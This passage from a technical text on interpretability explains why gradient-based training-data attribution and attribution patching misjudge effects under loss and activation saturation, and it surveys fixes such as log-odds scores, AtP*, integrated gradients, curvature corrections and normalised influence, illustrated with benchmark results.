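The model may have known the fact before the period that the researcher is tracing. In this case, which Akyürek and colleagues call "saturation", low scores for the fine-tuning documents are correct, and a better method would not need to raise them. In an intermediate case, the model might have ranked "Warsaw" just below "Paris" before fine-tuning, so that a small update was enough to change its answer. Novel-fact injection would count this as a newly learned fact, although the fine-tuning documents contributed little.

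The model may instead have learned the fact from those documents and fitted it so closely by the end of training that their gradients at the final parameters are short. Gradients from an earlier checkpoint can help here. They can also distinguish this case from prior knowledge, since a fact that the model already knew has a short gradient at every checkpoint.

Many documents may also have taught the fact together. Once the model has read a few of them, it predicts the answer well, and the remaining documents have small gradients even in the middle of training. As with the fifty copies of the encyclopaedia sentence about Curie, low scores for the individual documents do not mean the group had no effect. *TRAK* addresses this problem by computing its scores from several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, so some of the redundant documents are absent from each subset.

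### When the whole training loss is at its minimum

First-order information can also disappear without any confident predictions. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient of that average is zero. LeCun and colleagues built on this in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), a method for choosing which parameters to delete from a trained network. They expand the loss one order further than the first-order approximation:

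$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta) \cdot d + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\, d_i^2$$

Here $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameter $i$, and the method ignores the terms that combine two different parameters. It assumes that training has converged, so the gradient term is zero and the estimated change in loss from deleting a parameter comes from the second-derivative term. If a parameter has the value 2 and a second derivative of 3, setting it to zero raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 2^2 = 6$, even though the gradient is zero.

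At a minimum, the average gradient is zero, but unlike in loss saturation, the gradients of individual examples can remain large. Suppose half of the training sentences place Curie's birth in Warsaw and half in Paris, and the model gives each city a probability of 0.5. The logit gradient is (−0.5, 0.5) for every Warsaw sentence and (0.5, −0.5) for every Paris sentence. The average is zero, so it cannot show which parameters matter to the prediction, but the individual gradients still separate the two groups of sentences. Influence functions use these individual gradients, so their derivation can assume a minimum without making every score zero.

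### The CATT experiments

Yu and colleagues tested dilution with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), where they knew the source of every fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters, on invented knowledge. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, in this case 130 million.

In the main task, the model learns invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. The function names and values are new tokens, so the model cannot have seen them in pretraining. Another language model wrote the training documents, which are roughly 140 words each and range in style from tutorials to annotated test files. The queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is" and use a phrasing and input numbers that never appear in those documents. In a harder version, Yu and colleagues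 added a distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line that copies the wording of the queries and ends in the right value, but is about a different function.

They varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50, and measured the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method ranks in its top $N$. These are the results for 50 functions without distractors, where a random ranking would score 0.02:

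| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the gradients at the final parameters, and Grad-Cos is their cosine similarity. As expected, normalising whole documents makes almost no difference. EK-FAC is an influence function with an approximate Hessian. TRAK compresses log-odds gradients with a random projection, then multiplies each document's score by $1-p$ to convert back to cross-entropy.

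Only two methods work well at $N = 1$, and saturation alone doesn't explain why their recall falls as $N$ grows. Every run lasts about 1,000 steps, so the model reads each document 200 times at $N = 1$ but only four times at $N = 50$. It fits the documents less closely at $N = 50$, which should make saturation weaker. Removing the factor $1-p$ from TRAK leaves its recall at 0.07 for $N = 50$. Compressing each gradient to 126,976 numbers instead of 4,000 raises it to 0.51, so much of TRAK's lost recall comes from the compression.

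The evidence that saturation matters is much better for Grad-Dot. Yu and colleagues tried replacing the cross-entropy gradients in its document scores with log-odds gradients, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document instead of all of them.

| Grad-Dot's document score | One model, with distractors, N = 50 | Average over N, with distractors | Average over N, no distractors |
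|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy, top 10 tokens | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column has the figures that Yu and colleagues feature, and the averages help interpret them. The change in loss alone is enough without distractors, but selecting the top tokens becomes essential once distractors are added, partly because the documents differ so much in length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 250, so an average over all tokens gives each token in a distractor about twenty times the weight of a token in a real document. Adding up the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raises recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85 without any selection of tokens.

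Yu and colleagues also measured how saturated the documents were, using one minus the average token probability. In the version with distractors, this was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the documents that state the facts and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which the model fitted poorly. When they multiplied the log-odds scores of whole documents by this quantity, which gives the most weight to the documents the model learned least from, recall fell to 0.02 or less for every method they tried.

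Both changes help less on a second task, in which the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues and then has to apply them to unfamiliar objects. Grad-Dot's average recall rises from 0.04 to 0.31 and EK-FAC's from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 still scores 1.00.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts of its own, provides some support. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At saturated checkpoints, the model's fluency predicted the behaviour label at least as well as any of the gradient methods. Only the gradient of the tokens that trigger the behaviour gave a signal that held up in all three training runs.

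CATT is a favourable setting for the log-odds loss in several ways. Every answer is a single token, so CATT doesn't test facts that take a whole sentence to express. LoRA fine-tuning on one narrow task is also unlike pretraining, and it damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5 per cent to 31.5 after training on the functions and to 19.7 with distractors. Fine-tuning this intensive probably saturates documents far more than a single pass through a web corpus would. Finally, someone has to choose how many top tokens to keep. Ten works well for the functions, but the best number is larger for the queue rules, and a real corpus has no labels to tune it on.

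### Does the log-odds loss repair the trace?

Yu and colleagues trained all their models on cross-entropy, so a log-odds score does not describe the updates that training made. To measure what TracIn measures, which is how much a step on a document lowered the query's loss, the score should include the factor $1-p$. A step on a token with a probability of 0.99 moves the parameters a hundredth as far as its log-odds gradient would suggest, so ignoring the factor overstates the document's effect.

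The case for the log-odds loss is better if we want to know what removing a document would do. For logistic regression, a one-layer model that chooses between two answers, *TRAK* gives a standard approximation to the effect of removing example $i$ on the log-odds of the query's answer:

$$\frac{x_q^{\top} A^{-1} x_i \,(1-p_i)}{1 - x_i^{\top} A^{-1} x_i \; p_i (1-p_i)}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_i$ are the inputs of the query and the training example, and $A$ is the curvature of the training loss, in which every example has the weight $p(1-p)$. The term subtracted in the denominator is the example's leverage, $h$. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature along $x_i$ comes from the example itself. If the query and the training example are identical, the whole expression simplifies to

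$$\frac{h}{p_i\,(1-h)}$$

and the factor $1-p$ has disappeared. For one of fifty identical documents, $h$ is 0.02 and removal changes the log-odds by about 0.02. For a document that is nearly the only source of its fact, with a leverage of 0.82, the effect is about 4.6, enough to reduce the probability from 0.99 to 0.5. In this simple model, then, a confident prediction does not make a document unimportant. What matters is whether other documents support the same parameters.

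A plain dot product has no curvature term to cancel the factor $1-p$. TRAK has one, but it omits the weights $p(1-p)$ from the curvature because they were found to make little difference, and it keeps the factor $1-p$. Removing that factor as well can restore the balance, at least in logistic regression. For EK-FAC, Yu and colleagues switched the gradients to log-odds but kept the cross-entropy curvature, so the resulting score is not the influence function of either loss.

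Retraining is a direct test of the removal question. Yu and colleagues used the same 50 FTRACE-TREX facts as in their retraining of mT5-small without the labelled sentences, and had each method rank the training examples for every fact. They removed the highest-ranked examples until 11,522 were gone, which is the number of labelled proponents for the 50 facts, and trained the model again with eight random seeds. Models retrained on the full corpus got 86 per cent of the facts right on average. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by this many percentage points (with standard errors):

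| Method | Usual score | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 |
| EK-FAC | 30 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 ± 3 | 22 ± 3 |

Removing BM25's choices lowered accuracy by 15 points. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference to the log-odds scores, which suggests that changing the loss is the more general of the two fixes.

The rise from 8 to 40 for TRAK is large, but it starts from a low figure. The original experiment in *TRAK* found a drop of 34 points with the factor left in. That experiment combined ten models, whereas Yu and colleagues used one. It also measured the drop from 100 per cent, so it counted facts that a retrained model gets wrong even when no documents are removed. If such facts again accounted for about 14 points, the original method still caused a drop of around 20. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the single-model version.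 The log-odds rankings also affected facts they did not target. With TRAK's log-odds ranking, accuracy on other facts of the same relations fell by 11.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the usual score. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the removed documents had taught the model what kind of answer a relation calls for.

The log-odds loss still doesn't distinguish between what the model learned from a document and what it already knew. Suppose the model reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" four times. It predicts "in" with a probability of 0.99 on every pass, and "Warsaw" with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Cross-entropy weights each token's gradient by one minus its probability. Over the four passes, these weights add up to 0.04 for "in" and 1.60 for "Warsaw", so "Warsaw" had about forty times as much weight in the parameter updates. At the final probabilities, cross-entropy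 gives both tokens a weight of 0.01 and log-odds gives both a weight of 1, so neither loss shows that the model learned "Warsaw" during these passes but could already predict "in".

This hardly matters for the invented functions in CATT, whose answer tokens are all new to the model. In FTRACE-TREX, however, every answer stands between two formatting markers that the model predicts almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues excluded both markers from the loss. Otherwise, the log-odds loss would have given them full weight in every document. Ordinary text has no fixed format that shows which tokens to leave out.

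## When an active component has almost no gradient

Switching to the log-odds loss removes the factor $1-p$, but a gradient can also be close to zero for a reason unrelated to the model's confidence. In activation saturation, a strongly active neuron feeds into a function that has levelled off, so a small change to the neuron makes almost no difference to the output, although removing the neuron would. This mainly affects localisation, because a gradient-based search for the parts of the model responsible for a fact can give very low scores to parts the answer depends on.

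### A flat slope and a large effect

Suppose a component with activity $x$ adds $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ to the logit of "Warsaw". Removing the component when $x = 1$ changes $x to 0$ and reduces its contribution from 0.993 to 0, so the logit falls by 0.993. The slope of $f$ is $5e^{-5x}$, which is only 0.034 at $x = 1$. The first-order approximation therefore gives a fall of 0.034, which is about 29 times too small.

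This can happen even when the model isn't confident. Suppose "Warsaw" and "Paris" are the only possible answers and each has a probability of 0.5 while the component is active. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of "Warsaw" is then −0.5, far from zero. Removing the component lowers the probability of "Warsaw" to 0.27, but the gradient predicts a drop to only 0.49. Using the log-odds as the loss doesn't fix this, because the slope inside the model is still 0.034.

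For a single-token answer, loss saturation doesn't change how gradients rank components, because it multiplies every component's gradient by the same factor, $1-p$. Activation saturation shrinks only some components' gradients, so it can move an important component to the bottom of the ranking.

Redundancy can hide a component from the gradient as well as from ablation. Suppose two components with activities $a$ and $b$ produce the output $y = \min(1, a+b)$, and both activities are 1. Their sum is 2, and a small change to either one leaves it above 1, so both gradients are zero. Consistent with the zero gradients, removing either component alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both would reduce it to zero.

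Something similar can happen when the backup is not active from the start. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that when researchers alter a component, later ones may change their behaviour to compensate. The measured effect then understates the earlier component's contribution.

### Estimating a swap from a gradient

Researchers often replace a component's activation instead of deleting it. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Marie Curie was born in", and on a reference prompt, such as "Albert Einstein was born in". They then rerun the clean prompt with one component's activation taken from the reference run, and measure how much the output changes. Each component needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from prompt to output. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron as a separate component at every token, which gives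 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $n$ is a component's activation and $M$ the output that the researchers measure, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \left(n_{\text{ref}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is the same first-order approximation, with $d$ as the difference between the two activations. For any number of components, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

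The estimate depends on which run we use to compute the gradient. In the toy example, the slope at $x = 1$ predicts an effect of 0.034. If we start from $x = 0$ and restore the component, the slope and the predicted effect are both 5. The true effect is 0.993 in both directions.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One of their prompt pairs asks which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing in its place in the reference prompt. They ranked the components by estimated effect, then measured each one's true effect, starting from the top. Attribution patching found the important components with fewer forward passes than the other shortcuts they tried, but it ranked some of them very low. These false negatives are more serious here than false positives, because researchers discover that a component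 was overrated when they measure it, but they may stop before they reach one that was underrated.

Many of the false negatives came from attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A head gives each earlier token a match score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Suppose a head scores only two tokens, and "Curie" scores 6 higher than the other. The weight on "Curie" is then 0.998, and its slope with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025. If a swap changes the difference from 6 to −6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.03, but it falls by 0.995.

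To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly after each swap and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Recomputing the softmax for all heads together takes less computation than two forward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this step accounted for most of the improvement on attention components for the Barcelona prompt.

False negatives also arise when effects cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

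For these cases, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When they block the layer with the opposing effect, the estimate in the example becomes 1.00. This fix matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair. Together with the softmax fix, it makes up their improved method, AtP\*.

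As evidence for cancellation, they report the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons that the repair helped most. Two ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third was zero, so any cancellation for that neuron must have been between two indirect routes.

Normalisation layers, which rescale a list of activations to a standard size, can also hide an effect. A simplified version divides the list by its length. If a swap changes the activations from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the normalised list changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At (10, 0), slightly changing the first entry doesn't change the normalised list, so the gradient for that entry is zero. The first-order approximation therefore predicts (1, 1), which includes the new second entry but misses the loss of the first.

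Kramár and colleagues pass on a recommendation to treat the divisor as fixed, which came from their co-author Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching. In this example, dividing by 10 throughout gives the correct (0, 1), because the two lists are equally long. Kramár and colleagues think the change would help most with large components, but they leave testing this to later work. Large components are harder to approximate in any case, since swapping a whole layer is a bigger change than swapping one neuron.

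### How far off the estimates are

Several studies in 2026 measured these errors directly and got very different results. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimated and true effects for attention heads across 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects on each task, then divided it by the range of true effects.

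The error was between 42 and 69 per cent on the five factual tasks and between 7 and 44 per cent on the other nine. The factual prompts differ from their reference prompts by one randomly chosen word, which may produce unnatural activations. But the prompts for some of the easier tasks differ in the same way, so this can't fully explain the larger errors.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found much smaller errors for single neurons. They measured every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The summed errors were 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the summed effects, and 1.8 per cent for factual prompts. Zhang and Wang had reported an error of 61 per cent on facts for the same model's attention heads.

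The real difference may be smaller than it looks, because the two measures are not equivalent. The sum over all neurons includes thousands that were easy to estimate, whereas Zhang and Wang's figure covers only the five heads that mattered most. Zhang and Wang also measured the log probability of the right answer, while the later study used the difference between two logits. Kramár and colleagues had warned that a logit difference might favour attribution patching, because it involves no final softmax. But they had also expected smaller components to behave more linearly, and the low error for neurons is consistent with that.

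In the worst results, the estimates have no useful relation to the true effects. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters to check bracket sequences. He replaced each component's activation with its average and compared the change in loss with the estimate from attribution patching. Across five training runs, the correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70m, a model of ordinary text, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were ten to a hundred times too small.

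McCann's explanation is that gradients are small and noisy once training has converged, which is closer to loss saturation than to a flat activation. This is plausible for the bracket task, where a trained model can be almost certain of every answer. It applies less clearly to Pythia-70m, because ordinary text remains hard to predict. McCann swapped whole blocks of that model, which are large components, and calculated the correlation of 0.05 from only six of them.

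Attribution patching can also fail in models that control robots from images and written commands. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.089 between estimated and true effects in one such model, π0.5, which is too small to distinguish from chance. For changes to directions in the command, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

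### Integrated gradients

A single slope fails on $f$ because the slope is steep near $x = 0$ and flat near $x = 1$. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the whole way between the two. The researcher chooses a baseline $x'$, such as zero, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual value. The method averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the distance:

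$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For the toy function with a baseline of zero, this gives

$$\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\, d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$$

which is exactly the effect of removing the component. In practice, software replaces the integral by an average over a few points. With five points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the slopes are 3.03, 1.12, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.06, and their average is 0.953. If the points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 instead, the average is 0.578. A few steps already improve greatly on 0.034, but their placement matters when the slope changes quickly.

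The result for $f$ reflects a general property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines this to mean that the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline.

Integrated gradients can also handle redundancy if all the inputs move together. For $y = \min(1, a+b)$, let $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate. Both gradients are 1 until the sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Each component therefore receives a score of 0.5.

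This repair no longer works if each component has its own path while the others keep their actual values. With $b$ fixed at 1, the output is already 1 before $a$ begins to rise, so $a$ receives zero. For a single component, completeness makes the score equal the effect of the swap, so the method reproduces single ablation, including its blind spot. McCann used this version and raised the correlation to above 0.9995 on every bracket model and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. He notes that the match follows from the mathematics, so it confirms the calculation but is not independent evidence about how the model works.

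### The choice of baseline and path

Completeness fixes the total only for a given baseline. With a baseline of 0.8 instead of 0, the toy component's score falls from 0.993 to 0.012, because $f$ hardly changes between 0.8 and 1. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including zeros, the average input, and training examples.

The baseline determines what the scores for a fact explain. If the reference prompt names a German physicist, the scores divide up the difference between the model's output for Curie's birthplace and its output for his. If it names someone else born in Warsaw, the output barely changes, and the scores have to add up to about zero however the model stores the fact. A baseline of zero activations avoids this problem, but the model may never produce such activations on real text.

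The scores also depend on the path, even when its endpoints are fixed. In the redundancy example, the straight path gives each component 0.5. If $a$ rises to 1 before $b$ does, $a$ receives the whole score and $b$ receives nothing. Both divisions satisfy completeness, so completeness doesn't determine which is right. Moving both inputs together is a reasonable convention because it treats them equally, but it isn't a fact about the model. The same choices affect the search for "knowledge neurons", individual neurons said to store facts, because that search uses integrated gradients.

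Giving every component its own path also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten steps per attention head, a single task would take about 25 days of processor time on an eight-billion-parameter model. That is hard to justify for predicting the effect of a swap, because one forward pass per component measures the effect exactly.

### Integrating over all the connections at once

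A shared path is far cheaper. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores the connections between components, which researchers call edges. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use it to find the connections involved in answering two-step factual questions, such as who leads the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The corrupted prompt names Lionel Messi instead. For an edge $e$ that carries the activation $x_e$, the score is

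$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right) \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x(k/m)\big)}{\partial x_e}$$

Here $L$ is the output measure and $x(k/m)$ is a blend of the two prompts' input embeddings, from mostly Messi to entirely Santos. Every edge uses the same $m$ gradients, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges. Zhao and colleagues use $m = 5$. The sum includes the clean endpoint but not the corrupted one, as did the set of points that gave 0.578 for the toy function.

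The embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations inside the model follow whatever curve the blended inputs produce. The score multiplies the average gradient along that curve by the difference between the activations at its two ends. The edge scores are therefore not guaranteed to add up to the change in output, a property called completeness that integrated gradients has for its own inputs. The method does still sample the gradient away from the saturated endpoint.

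Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, used ablation to check EAP-IG rankings. They looked for the parts of two three-billion-parameter models that raise the confidence the models express in wrong answers. The corrupted prompt replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one. The 3,000 highest-ranked edges, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, reproduced at least about 70 per cent of the effect on their own, and the share levelled off above 85 per cent as the circuit grew. Removing those 3,000 edges eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the confidence signal. This is good evidence that the selected edges together carry most of the effect, but attributing the result to the integration would require the same test with plain edge attribution patching.

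The scores of individual components were less reliable. In the Llama model, several early blocks ranked among the top ten, but ablating them one at a time had no effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these blocks only relay the signal. Redundancy or the design of the test could also explain the result. They swapped activations only at the last token, but the two prompts differ in an answer that appears earlier. If the early blocks act at the answer's position, a swap at the last token would miss their effect.

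Adding up the effects of single ablations can also count one contribution several times. For the Qwen model, the separate effects of the top ten components added up to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. One would expect this from components that work in a chain, since ablating any one of them stops the same signal. The redundancy example showed the reverse, with separate effects of zero and a nonzero joint effect.

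### Corrections from curvature

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, their corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The abbreviation stands for Hessian-vector product, a way to compute $H\delta$ without writing out the whole table. A multi-step version divides the swap into $K$ equal parts and computes a new slope and curvature for each.

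The toy function shows why the steps are necessary. At $x = 1$, the curvature term raises the estimated effect of removal from 0.034 to 0.118, still far below 0.993. Five steps give an estimate of 0.867. Where the function has flattened out, its slope and curvature are both small, so one measurement there contains almost no information about the steep part.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from curvature in how the rest of the network responds to a swap, not from the neuron's own curvature. They found almost no correlation between the two kinds of curvature (0.04), and a correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent. This rules out a simple local correction for neurons. They didn't test the exact softmax recalculation of Kramár and colleagues, which applies to attention heads.

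These are some of their errors for the five most important heads, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
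| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

In the names task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The five-step correction removes more than 80 per cent of the error in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, the swap is so large that the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. For facts, even the five-step correction removes less than a quarter of the error in every model.

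The remaining errors in the last column are puzzling. Zhang and Wang give each head its own path, so by completeness, the result should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on the names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and about 18.5 per cent with 35. Curvature can't explain this unless the output changes extremely abruptly along the path. Some of the reported error may come from a mismatch between the swap they measured and the one they integrated. If so, the figures for facts overstate the error caused by the linear approximation.

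The corrections improve some rankings. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked the head 27th. Adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the curvature term to the original estimate to flag unreliable estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

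Researchers may not need to correct the flagged estimates, since they could measure the effects exactly instead. A one-step correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes per component, while an exact measurement takes one forward pass. In the later study, Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B with factual prompts. Five-step corrections for 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer and left the overall error at 1.76 per cent. Measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 seconds. Part of the difference is due to software, since exact measurements are easy to run in batches.

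Their own method chooses its few exact measurements more carefully. On each prompt, they measure 64 neurons spread over the whole range of estimates, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the neurons they haven't measured. This correction works because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. They then measure the 192 neurons with the largest estimates. On factual prompts, the method reduced the error from 1.83 to 1.23 per cent and took 1.3 seconds per layer.

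The errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so Zhang and colleagues learned a correction for each attention head from 50 prompts and applied it to new ones. This procedure lowered the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models, but raised the error on the names task by 52 per cent in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B.

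## How the norm changes the ranking of training examples

Even an accurate gradient does not rank training examples by itself. To turn two gradients into a score, a researcher has to decide how much each parameter counts and whether an example with a longer gradient should score higher. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (10, −2) and (1, 1).

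| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 8 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.55 | 1 |
| Dot product, first parameter weighted by 0.01 | −1.9 | 1.01 |

A wins by a factor of four on the first score and loses on the second. On the third it counts as harmful.

### Why no inner product is neutral

All three scores are based on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two gradients into one number:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_M = a^{\top} M\, b$$

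The matrix $M$ sets the weight of each parameter and each pair of parameters. The ordinary dot product gives every parameter a weight of 1 and every pair a weight of 0. The third row of the table uses the weights 0.01 and 1, so A scores 0.01 × 10 − 2 = −1.9. An inner product defines a norm, or measure of length, as $\sqrt{\langle a, a \rangle_M}$, so each $M$ has its own version of the cosine.

The ordinary dot product depends on the units of the parameters, so it isn't a neutral choice. Suppose a programmer rewrites the model so that it stores the first parameter as a number ten times as large and divides by ten before using it. The model gives the same answers as before, but a change of 1 in the stored number now has a tenth of the effect, so the first entry of every gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size. The query's gradient becomes (0.1, 1), A's becomes (1, −2) and B's becomes (0.1,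 1). The ordinary dot product with the query's gradient is now −1.9 for A and 1.01 for B, as in the third row.

Each ranking is correct for its own version of the model, because the two versions train differently. Gradient descent on the rewritten model moves the first parameter a hundred times more slowly, so a step on A would increase the query's loss. There is therefore a correct inner product for measuring what a training step did, but to choose it we have to know how the training run moved the parameters.

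### Dot products and outliers

The dot product is the right choice for plain gradient descent. A step on A lowers the query's loss by about 8 times the learning rate, compared with about 2 times for B. A helps more even though part of its gradient points away from the query's.

An example with a very long gradient scores highly for many unrelated queries, which probably explains TracIn's poor results without unit normalisation in 2022. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) examines the same problem in influence functions. It corrects for it by ranking examples by how much each would affect the query if every example could change the model by the same amount.

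In the derivation of the influence function, extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$ shifted the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. If this shift may have a length of at most $\delta$, the largest weight allowed is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z) \rVert$. Multiplying by the influence $I(z,q)$ and dropping the constant $\delta$ gives the score

$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z) \rVert}$$

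This is the cosine between the query's gradient and the shift in parameters that learning from $z$ would cause, multiplied by the length of the query's gradient, which is the same for every $z$. In a second version, Barshan and colleagues limit the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters, and divide by $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$. The result is also a cosine, but with the inverse curvature as its inner product.

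The two limits can lead to very different scores. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, two training examples had influence scores of 0.1 and 10, a hundredfold difference. Limiting the change in losses gives them scores of 0.32 and 3.16, a tenfold difference, while limiting the shift in parameters gives both a score of 1.

Barshan and colleagues tested relative influence on a classifier of small photographs, retrieving the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence functions repeatedly returned the same images, only 4,869 different ones in all, and the model gave these an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. We would expect the lower probability for ordinary influence from the factor $1-p$, since poorly fitted examples have longer gradients.

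Normalising by gradient length, however, discards real differences in how much training examples affect the model. For 100 test images of handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training example and retrained a simple classifier. Removing the example chosen by ordinary influence changed the parameters and training losses about ten times as much as removing the one chosen by relative influence. These are effects on the whole model, so they don't show which example mattered more to the individual test image. Normalising suits a user who wants a typical example to explain a prediction, but an engineer looking for a mislabelled source may need the outlier.

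### Following the optimiser

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales gradients much as Adafactor does. It keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the parameters in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses this update in the first-order approximation. It compares the query's raw gradient with the update Adam would make on the training example. Only the training gradient needs rescaling, because only the training example changes the parameters.

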